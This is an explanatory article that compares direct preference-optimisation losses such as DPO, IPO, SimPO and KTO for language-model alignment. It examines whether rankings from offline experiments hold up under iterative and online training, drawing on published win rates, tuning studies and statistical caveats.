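# Do rankings of offline preference methods transfer to iterative and online alignment training?

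## What is being ranked, and how do offline, iterative and online training differ?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses rather than on examples to imitate. It comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to reproduce good answers to sample prompts. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The chosen and rejected responses form a preference pair. Training then shifts probability towards responses like the chosen one and away from responses like the rejected one.

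The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which scores responses to prompts, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring responses. In 2023 researchers began to publish methods that skip both steps and train the language model directly on the pairs by minimising a formula called the preference loss. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Its many rivals include Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).

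A paper that introduces a new loss normally ranks it against older ones. For instance, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each loss on the same public dataset, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare each copy's answers to 805 questions with its own. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the SimPO copy won 21.5% of the comparisons, DPO 15.1%, KTO 13.1%, IPO 11.8% and SLiC 10.9%. The starting model won 8.4%.

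Large developers tend instead to sample responses from the model they are training, label them with a reward model or a judge, train on the result, and repeat. The question of transfer is whether a loss that outperforms others on someone else's fixed dataset also does so in this process.

### From a preference pair to DPO

Given a prompt $x$, the language model produces a response $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses.

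To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

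Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). If their rewards are equal, $y_w$ has a 50% chance of being preferred. If its reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if higher by 3, 95%. The model cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real preferences do contain cycles.

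RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs under this assumption and then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model that usually comes from supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only reliable on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because a policy trained to maximize reward alone tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

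Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. A few lines of algebra, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes out in full, turn the RLHF objective for one prompt into

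$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds over another response by about 22,000.

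That solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues solved for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice in terms of two policies and nothing else. Put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the values of its parameters that make the observed choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

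$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-probability that a response has gained, or lost if the number is negative, relative to the reference policy.

Because this derivation doesn't depend on who wrote the responses, DPO would reach the same $\pi^*$ with any model's responses, given unlimited pairs that covered every possible response and a policy flexible enough to fit them. But actual datasets hold perhaps tens of thousands of pairs, so the choice of responses can matter a good deal.

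### The losses in one notation

The expression that $\beta$ multiplies in the DPO loss turns up in several of its rivals too. It is the log-ratio margin:

$$\rho=h(y_w)-h(y_l)$$

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, and the trained policy gives them −118 and −114. The chosen response's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 4, so $\rho$ is 6. If training starts from the reference policy, every pair begins at $\rho=0$.

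Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that DPO, IPO and SLiC each average a function of $\beta\rho$ over the pairs and differ only in that function. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO the squared loss and SLiC the hinge loss, all of which are standard in statistical classification. SimPO also uses the logistic loss, but applies it to a different quantity, $s$, explained below.

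| Loss | Formula for one pair | When a pair stops pushing the policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$ | Never, though the push fades as $\rho$ grows |
| IPO | $(\beta\rho-1)^2$ | At $\rho=1/\beta$; beyond that it pulls back |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-\beta\rho)$ | At $\rho=1/\beta$ and everywhere beyond |
| SimPO | $\log(1+e^{\gamma-\beta s})$ | Never, though the push fades once $\beta s$ is well above $\gamma$ |

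IPO was designed to fix a problem that DPO has with unanimous labels. If everyone prefers $y_w$, the Bradley-Terry probability is 1, which requires an infinite reward gap, so the DPO loss keeps falling as $\rho$ grows without limit. No value of $\beta$ then lets the KL penalty keep the policy near the reference. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. Azar, Rowland and colleagues therefore dropped the hidden reward in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). IPO maximises the probability of winning a comparison against the behaviour policy (the model that generated the training responses), minus a KL penalty. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the incentive to move away from the reference is bounded, and the resulting loss has a fixed target for $\rho$. The drawback is that every pair has the same target,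 which, according to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), strengthens the training signal on near-ties and weakens it on clear-cut pairs.

We can see how far apart the losses are by calculating the margin that minimizes each one at a given level of annotator agreement. The calculation uses two responses that many annotators compare, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
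|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 6 | 10 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 | 10 or more |

DPO, IPO and SLiC lead to different policies. In DPO, the learned margin between two responses follows the log-odds of the share of annotators who prefer the first. In IPO, the margin increases linearly with that share, and in SLiC it depends only on which response the majority prefers.

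Using the same $\beta$ for every method isn't quite a fair comparison, because its effect depends on how each loss is written. The table's IPO formula, $(\beta\rho-1)^2$, uses Tang and colleagues' scaling. The original is $(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2$, which is the same curve up to a constant factor if $\beta=2\tau$. Other papers keep the original form but rename $\tau$ as $\beta$. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this and set $\beta$ to 0.1 for every loss, so its IPO loss had a target margin of 5, while its SLiC loss went flat only at 10.

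Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) published SLiC in *SLiC-HF* shortly before DPO appeared. They wanted to reduce the memory taken up by extra networks and the time spent sampling in the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF. Their version applies the hinge to plain log-probabilities, with no reference policy, and adds a supervised term that keeps the model close to good example text. Later work added the reference ratio. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, use that later form under the name SLiC, as do Tang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, while Meng and colleagues ranked the original. SLiC scores in different papers can therefore come from different formulas.

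SimPO answers two complaints about DPO. One is practical: DPO has to evaluate a second model, the reference, on every response. The other is that DPO rewards the wrong thing. In the worked example above $\rho$ was a healthy 6, yet the trained policy still found the rejected response more likely than the chosen one (−114 against −118), and when the model generates text there is no reference policy around to correct for that. After DPO training, Meng and colleagues found, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore works with the difference in log-probability per token,

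$$s=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens. Dividing by length matters because long responses have lower total log-probability simply for being long. SimPO also asks the chosen response to win by a set amount, $\gamma$. With the reference policy gone, no term in the formula holds the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and a varied dataset for that, and report that the drift stayed low in practice.

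*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method designed to learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, which are cheaper and more plentiful than pairwise comparisons. For each response, KTO measures how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference policy does, and compares that value with a baseline, an estimate of the policy's overall KL drift. The loss rewards the policy for placing good responses above the baseline and bad ones below it. If the policy raises these values indiscriminately, the baseline rises too and the policy gains nothing. The reward levels off in both directions, so examples far from the baseline have little effect on the model. This makes KTO fairly tolerant of mislabelled data, but it may leave hard examples unlearned. Where only pairs exist, KTO treats each as one good and one bad example. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that no loss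 of this general kind is best in every setting, which is a reason not to assume that rankings transfer.

### Four ways to supply the pairs

Any of these losses will run on any suitably labelled responses. What separates the training regimes is who wrote the responses, and when.

In the cheapest regime, the researcher downloads a dataset of preference pairs that other models or people wrote and trains on it once. The ranking quoted at the start came from this set-up. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, describe a slightly different procedure, in which the reference policy writes both responses and humans then label them. They add that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets. If the model that generated the dataset is unavailable, they suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen responses so that the reference policy resembles the source of the data.

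A single pass over self-generated data follows the outline more closely. In their second set-up Meng and colleagues took models that had already been through instruction tuning, had each model write five responses to every prompt, and scored the five with a small ranking model, PairRM. The best became the chosen response and the worst the rejected one. Then they trained once, as before. (This set-up also changes the starting model, so a difference between their two rankings has more than one possible cause.)

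In iterative training, the developer repeats that procedure over several rounds. In each round, the model writes responses, a reward model or judge labels them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. The updated model then writes the next batch. Training is fully online when each round lasts a single update, so every step uses responses the model has just produced.

Xu and colleagues treat the last three regimes as different values of one parameter, the number of labelling phases, $F$. Their summarisation runs last 625 steps with 16 pairs per step, or 10,000 pairs in all. At $F=1$ the starting model writes all the pairs before training begins. At $F=2$ it writes half, and the half-trained model writes the rest. At $F=625$ the current model writes a new batch at every step. The number of labels is the same throughout, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most. Xu and colleagues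 call $F=1$ offline even though the model generates its own data, whereas in much of the literature "offline" means training on data the model didn't generate. Offline rankings from two papers can therefore come from rather different experiments.

| Regime | Author of the responses | New data during training? | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, borrowed data | Other models or people | No | No |
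| One pass, self-generated data | The starting model | No | Only at the first step |
| Iterative | The latest model at the start of each round | Yes, between rounds | Only at the start of each round |
| Every step | The current policy | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns are often confused. Training is online if the dataset is not fixed before training starts, and on-policy if the responses come from the policy being updated. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction, and Xu and colleagues treat on-policy training as a special case of online training. Iterative training is online because new data keep arriving, but by the end of a round the policy is learning from text that an earlier version of itself wrote. Self-generated data in a single pass are offline, yet very nearly on-policy for the first few steps.

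Changing which policy generates the responses can also change the solution a loss leads to. Calandriello and colleagues define online IPO as ordinary IPO with the current policy in place of the old behaviour policy. The policy then trains against itself instead of a fixed opponent, and training settles at a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat when the KL penalty is counted in the score. Offline and online IPO therefore have different solutions, so a ranking of one is not automatically evidence about the other. For DPO, if Bradley-Terry holds, the RLHF solution $\pi^*$ is a stationary point both offline and online.

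Reinforcement learning is also typically fully online, and three of its algorithms are repeatedly compared with the preference losses. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, uses a second network (the critic) to predict the expected score, and clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) drops the critic and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also drops the critic and measures each reward against the mean and spread of rewards in a group of responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents the critic-free methods as a way to save the memory and computation that PPO's critic uses.

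Methods are classed as offline or online more by habit than by necessity, though overviews sometimes present the regime as a property of the method. For example, the summary table by Raheja and Pochhi marks DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO as offline and PPO and GRPO as online. But Xu and colleagues and Calandriello and colleagues ran DPO, IPO and SLiC online, and Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a variant of PPO offline, on fixed responses with dummy rewards of +1 and −1. This variant did as well as DPO on all but the largest of their models.

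### Does online training win, and does the order survive?

Asking whether offline results carry over to online training can mean asking whether online training produces a better model than offline training, or whether the losses finish in the same order in both. The first question has attracted far more attention. Lambert addresses it when he reviews the debate and finds DPO-style methods "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. *SLiC-HF* also reports a relevant result. Moving from borrowed to self-generated pairs raised the model's win rate against human-written summaries from 82.9% to 86.2% when a ranking model labelled the new pairs, but not when a reward model did (82.4%). The ranking model was also the judge, which may have inflated the 86.2% figure. The experiment used only one loss, so it can't show whether the order of losses carries over.

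Only the second question is about transfer, and the two can have quite different answers in the same data. In the summarisation test of Xu and colleagues, which counts how often a reward model scores the model's summary above the human one, every loss gained from on-policy data:

| Loss | Offline | On-policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | 74.0% | 82.6% | 8.6 |
| DPO | 72.0% | 77.2% | 5.2 |
| IPO | 68.5% | 83.7% | 15.2 |

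All three losses do better with online training than with offline training, but their ranking changes, with IPO moving from last to first, a rank reversal against both of the others. Every loss could equally have gained exactly ten points, in which case online training would be far better and the offline ranking would transfer perfectly.

The usual measure of agreement between two orderings is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ methods, let $d_i$ be the difference between method $i$'s rank in one regime and its rank in the other. If there are no ties,

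$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orderings give 1, exactly opposite orderings give −1, and unrelated ones average out at 0. The trouble is that most experiments on this subject compare very few losses. Take three invented methods that finish A, B, C offline. Online there are only six ways they can finish:

| Online order | $\sum d_i^2$ | $r_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
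| A, C, B | 2 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | 6 | −0.5 |
| C, A, B | 6 | −0.5 |
| C, B, A | 8 | −1 |

With three methods, a random online order would match the offline ranking one time in six, and the rank correlation would be 0.5 or higher half the time. The offline winner would win again one time in three. A perfect match by chance is rarer than one in twenty only with four or more methods (one in 24 with four, one in 120 with five). Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between methods. If A leads B by 0.1 points offline and trails by 0.1 online, and the three methods are otherwise in the same order, $r_s$ is 0.5 instead of 1. It would also be 0.5 if A had lost a lead of twenty points.

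Xu and colleagues' results show how fragile the correlation between offline and on-policy rankings is. It is −0.5 on summarisation alone but +0.5 on the average of all three tasks, which adds tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On that average, the rankings differ only in that IPO and SLiC swap the top two places. The offline harmlessness scores for IPO and SLiC are both reported as 90.1 ± 4.6, which may be a copying error. On summarisation, the offline IPO score had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three training runs, nearly as large as the gap between first and last place.

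## How firm are the rankings from single-pass offline comparisons?

In Meng and colleagues' ranking, SimPO scored 21.5% and IPO 11.8% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports 23.1% for SimPO and 24.5% for IPO on the same test, using the same Mistral base model and public datasets. Each group did its own supervised fine-tuning first, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, SimPO's lead of almost ten points became a small deficit even though both experiments were offline. If rankings change this much between offline experiments, a different order online is weak evidence that online training caused the difference.

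### What is left after equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that many published gaps came from the training recipe rather than the loss itself. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), for example, originally mixed preference learning with imitation of the chosen responses in a single stage, and had no $\beta$. When they moved the imitation into a separate earlier stage, as DPO does, ORPO's win rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, just above DPO's 23.4%. A related loss, Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), gained 43 points on a summarisation task once they added a $\beta$ and tuned it.

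For the main comparison, eight losses started from the same fine-tuned model. Each got at least six values of $\beta$, usually with several learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days, which helps explain why papers that introduce a loss rarely tune its rivals this thoroughly. These were the best values of $\beta$ for three of the losses:

| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Chat, Mistral 7B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
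|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

The best $\beta$ for DPO varies by a factor of more than 30. IPO is used here in its original form, where the target margin is $1/(2\beta)$, so its best target was 10 on one task and 500 on another. A shared $\beta$, as in Xu and colleagues' runs, may therefore be close to the best value for one loss and far from it for another. The largest value that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried for SimPO was 20, so its true optimum may be higher.

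With tuning done, most of the differences were small. On summarisation, seven of the eight losses beat the comparison summaries between 90.2% and 92.6% of the time. With 500 test summaries, each of those figures has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The other tasks gave these results, in per cent:

| Loss | Type | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
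| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. Cal-DPO, NCA and APO-Zero are less common pointwise losses. KTO was not among the eight. On Llama 8B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one by at least 3.6 points, and the four pairwise losses are within 1.5 points of each other.

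Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and on Llama 8B the actual division produced the largest gap. That gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can yield. But the eight losses also differ in other ways, so a more informative experiment keeps the score the same and changes only how the loss uses it. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with two further scores. On Qwen 14B, the pairwise version won by 2.4 points with one score and 0.9 with the other, but on Qwen 7B it won by only 0.2 and 0.3.

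Their explanation starts from the fact that some prompts attract high scores for all their responses. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the scores of the chosen and rejected response. Adding the same constant to both leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, because only $r_w-r_l$ matters. For ASFT, the slope of the loss under such a shift is

$$\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)-1$$

With $r_w=3$ and $r_l=1$ this is about 0.68. The order is already right, yet the loss would fall if both scores came down. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that a pointwise loss uses part of the model's capacity to remove these prompt-level offsets, which leaves less for hard examples. The model has enough capacity for both on very easy tasks and too little for either on very hard ones, so the gap should appear only at intermediate difficulty. They found that pattern in a toy network. With offsets in the data, pointwise losses fell behind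 at three hidden units and caught up once the network had more than four. This is a reasonable explanation of the results, though a network that small is very different from a language model.

DPO, IPO and SimPO are all pairwise methods, and their ranking is not stable. On chat, IPO leads the three with both Llama 8B and Mistral, but DPO leads on both maths models. Only the difference between types of loss is consistent, and Gorbatovski and colleagues don't extend that finding to online or iterative training.

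### Does a bigger model reverse the order?

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, varied model size while keeping the settings fixed. The study includes about 240 training runs, all in one codebase, on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training data for the preference losses were the models' own attempts at the training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, so this is offline training on self-generated data. The main score is the percentage of the 1,319 test problems for which the model's final answer is correct.

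| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Li's headline result is in the two "strict" columns. SimPO goes from last at 1.5B, more than ten points behind DPO, to first at 7B. Strict scoring counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format, whereas flexible scoring looks for the number elsewhere in the response too. Under the flexible rule SimPO drops to fourth of five and DPO leads. (A model can score lower under the lenient rule if, for instance, it goes on writing numbers after its formatted answer.)

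The rank correlation between the 1.5B and 7B orderings of the four preference losses is −0.8 with strict scoring and +0.4 with flexible scoring. With only four methods, though, a random order gives −0.8 or lower one time in six. Li accepts that format explains much of the reversal, because 7B models can mostly solve these problems and so differ in how reliably they present the answer. Reliable formatting matters when software has to read the output, but this is a narrower finding than a reversal in mathematical ability.

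Format distorts the 3B results much more. The untrained 3B model scores 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. After training, SimPO scores 6.9% and DPO 14.4% under strict scoring, but both still score above 40% under flexible scoring. The trend from 1.5B through 3B to 7B mainly reflects changes in formatting.

Something other than model size may also have contributed to the reversal at 7B. Li trained the smaller models in full but used LoRA at 7B, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also ran it at 3B and found almost no effect, with SimPO scoring 6.9% either way. This check is helpful, but it can't show what full training would do at 7B. The difference in training times is harder to dismiss. The 3B LoRA runs took 12 or 13 minutes each and the 7B runs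 took 335 to 362 minutes, although the larger model is little more than twice the size and the stated schedule is the same. Slow memory handling might account for the difference, but so might a longer training run, in which case size was not the only thing that changed.

SimPO's settings are a further problem. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, a ratio $\gamma/\beta$ of 5, and describes the study's settings as published defaults. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, however, Meng and colleagues recommended a ratio of 0.5. The ratio is SimPO's target for how far the chosen response's average log-probability per token should exceed the rejected one's. To reach a target of 5, the model would have to make the typical token of the chosen response about 150 times as likely as that of the rejected one. With a target this high, SimPO gives almost equal weight to pairs the model has learned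 and pairs it hasn't.

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a near-replication with tuned settings, training Qwen 2.5 7B on a public set of maths pairs and starting from the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one. On GSM8K, SimPO scored 78.9%, the lowest of the eight losses, while DPO scored 83.0%. So SimPO's reported win at 7B didn't hold when the settings, data and starting model changed, even though the model family and benchmark stayed the same.

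Li also tested the 1.5B models on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The spread between five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH. SimPO moved up to second, and Li's best method on GSM8K, a version of GRPO, fell from first to fourth. These positions mean very little, because with 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, the standard error of a single score is about 0.6 points, more than the distance from first to last. All these models trained on GSM8K problems, so the result is mainly evidence that the gaps between methods don't carry over to harder problems of another kind. On three general reasoning tests, the spread was 0.47 points.

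### Clean and noisy preferences

In experiments with language models, researchers rarely know which response was truly better. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* by using a simulated four-legged robot instead of a language model. The robot had already learned to run, and they used preference pairs to teach it to run without one of its legs. The simulator computes the true reward, so no judge is needed to score the result.

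Their dataset had 1,280 pairs of runs. In the clean version, one run in each pair came from the original robot and the other from a robot trained for the new task. In the mixed-quality version, chance decided which robot produced each run, so about half the pairs compared a robot with itself. In the noisy versions, they flipped 10% or 30% of the labels. They tuned every method separately on every dataset and averaged the reward over 25 trained robots:

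| Method | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| SLiC | 3,255 | 2,478 | 2,329 | 1,135 |
| Imitating the chosen run | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |

SimPO has the highest average on clean and mixed data, but its lead over IPO is within the margin of error. With 30% of the labels flipped, SimPO does far worse than the original robot, which scored 1,700 on the new task before any of this training, and plain imitation beats all four preference losses.

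Alfano and colleagues attribute SimPO's collapse to the lack of any supervised step or term. But they also describe giving SimPO ten rounds of supervised imitation first, as they did for DPO and IPO. SimPO more likely collapsed because it has neither a reference policy nor an imitation term to limit the model's drift once the labels become misleading.

These numbers are limited evidence about language models, because the robot's data cover most of the situations it can get into, while any preference dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible text. Alfano and colleagues ran into this problem with new losses they found by automated search. Several beat every hand-written loss on the robot, but the most flexible of these did poorly on language models.

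The rankings' dependence on data quality probably carries over to iterative and online training in some form, and it complicates any test of transfer. A developer who moves from a public dataset to fresh samples scored by a reward model changes the error rate of the labels, the mix of good and bad responses, and the source of those responses. If the ranking of methods then reverses, any of these changes could be the cause.

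### How an experiment can produce a winner

Every score depends partly on chance. A training run's random seed determines, among other things, the order in which the model sees its data, and a different order produces a slightly different model. Li discovered late that the software had ignored the seed when shuffling the data, so most supposedly independent runs were identical. This was never fixed at 7B, where the reported standard deviation of 0.0 for SimPO and DPO means one run each. The two-point gap between them under strict scoring therefore has no estimate of training noise. The limited number of test problems alone gives each score a standard error of about one point.

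Li fixed the fault at 1.5B and retrained each method with three real seeds. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% in the single original run to an average of 38.7%. KTO scored 51.3%, 53.2% and 48.9%, beating IPO with the second seed but losing to it by three points with the third.

The more methods a study tests, the more likely it is that one will appear to differ by chance. Li compared DPO with 19 other losses at 1.5B parameters, using five seeds for each. Even if none of them truly differed from DPO, 19 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0026 here. At that threshold, none of the 19 beat DPO, and only SimPO differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points worse.

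The experiment rules out large gains over DPO but not gains of the size that papers usually report, so it does not show that the losses are equivalent. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013, and still failed the corrected test. Li writes that five seeds are enough to detect a difference of one point. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, and a loss with the same spread would have to lead by about six points to pass. Li also notes that 12 of the 20 losses finished with exactly the same training loss on every seed, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies that vary for all 20.

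ODPO's score in this comparison, 48.4% against DPO's 49.8%, is another offline result, although Li's paper expands the name as "Online DPO". oxRL's *An Claude-friendly framework for any post-training*, the documentation of Li's own code, defines ODPO as Offset DPO, a variant that adds an offset to the preference margin, and lists OnlineDPO separately.

Tuning can favour methods with more settings even when every method is tuned by the same rules. According to *SimPER* (2025), the DPO and IPO losses each have one setting to tune and SimPO's has two. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three for KTO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the extra settings with helping both KTO and SimPO in its experiments. Suppose a researcher tries five values of each setting, in every combination, and reports the best score. DPO then gets 5 attempts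 and SimPO gets 25. Even if the settings made no difference and scores varied only by chance, with the 2.3-point standard deviation above, SimPO's best score would average about 1.8 points higher than DPO's. Giving each method the same number of runs removes that advantage, but the search then covers SimPO's settings more thinly than DPO's.

Reporting only the best run has a similar effect. On Llama 8B, ORPO has the highest single score in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, 28.3%. Averaging each method's three best configurations gives ORPO 25.7%, the lowest of the four pairwise losses. The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses remains with this averaging, which is a good reason to trust it more than the order within either group.

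*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest tuning exercise here, a Google-led comparison of 17 algorithms over more than 3,500 runs. It tested three values for each of three settings per algorithm and placed DPO and IPO in the leading group. The ranking isn't purely offline, because its version of DPO collected new preferences during training. Despite the thousands of training runs, the final comparison is imprecise, because the win rates rest on 200 prompts and a judge model that was right about 70% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are random, a true difference of ten points between two methods shows up as four, while the sampling error on each win rate is about 3.5 points.

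Besides making errors, judges can prefer longer answers, which can change a ranking. In a language-model test by Alfano and colleagues, a Gemma 7B model trained with SimPO won 32.5% of comparisons with GPT-4, and one trained with DPO won 30.7%, but after correction for length the figures were 25.8% and 31.0%. On a second dataset, DPO's win rate was about ten points higher even before the correction. Both losses used $\beta=0.05$, far below the values that worked well for SimPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' search. Length correction doesn't guarantee good answers either. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes PPO-trained models that did well on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy".

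The choice of benchmark can change which method ranks higher, even when the models stay the same. On Mistral, IPO narrowly beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, 24.5% to 23.1%. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model to judge answers, Gorbatovski and colleagues found SimPO ahead, 22.3% to 15.9%.

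## Do offline winners still win on the model's own responses?

The shortest step from the usual offline comparison towards what large developers do is to keep the single pass but let the model write its own training pairs. Meng and colleagues ran their comparison both ways. In their "Base" settings they gave a pretrained model some supervised fine-tuning and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 prompts with responses from other models. In their "Instruct" settings they trained the finished chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the models' own answers to the same prompts. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

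| Loss | Mistral, borrowed | Mistral, self-generated | Llama, borrowed | Llama, self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |

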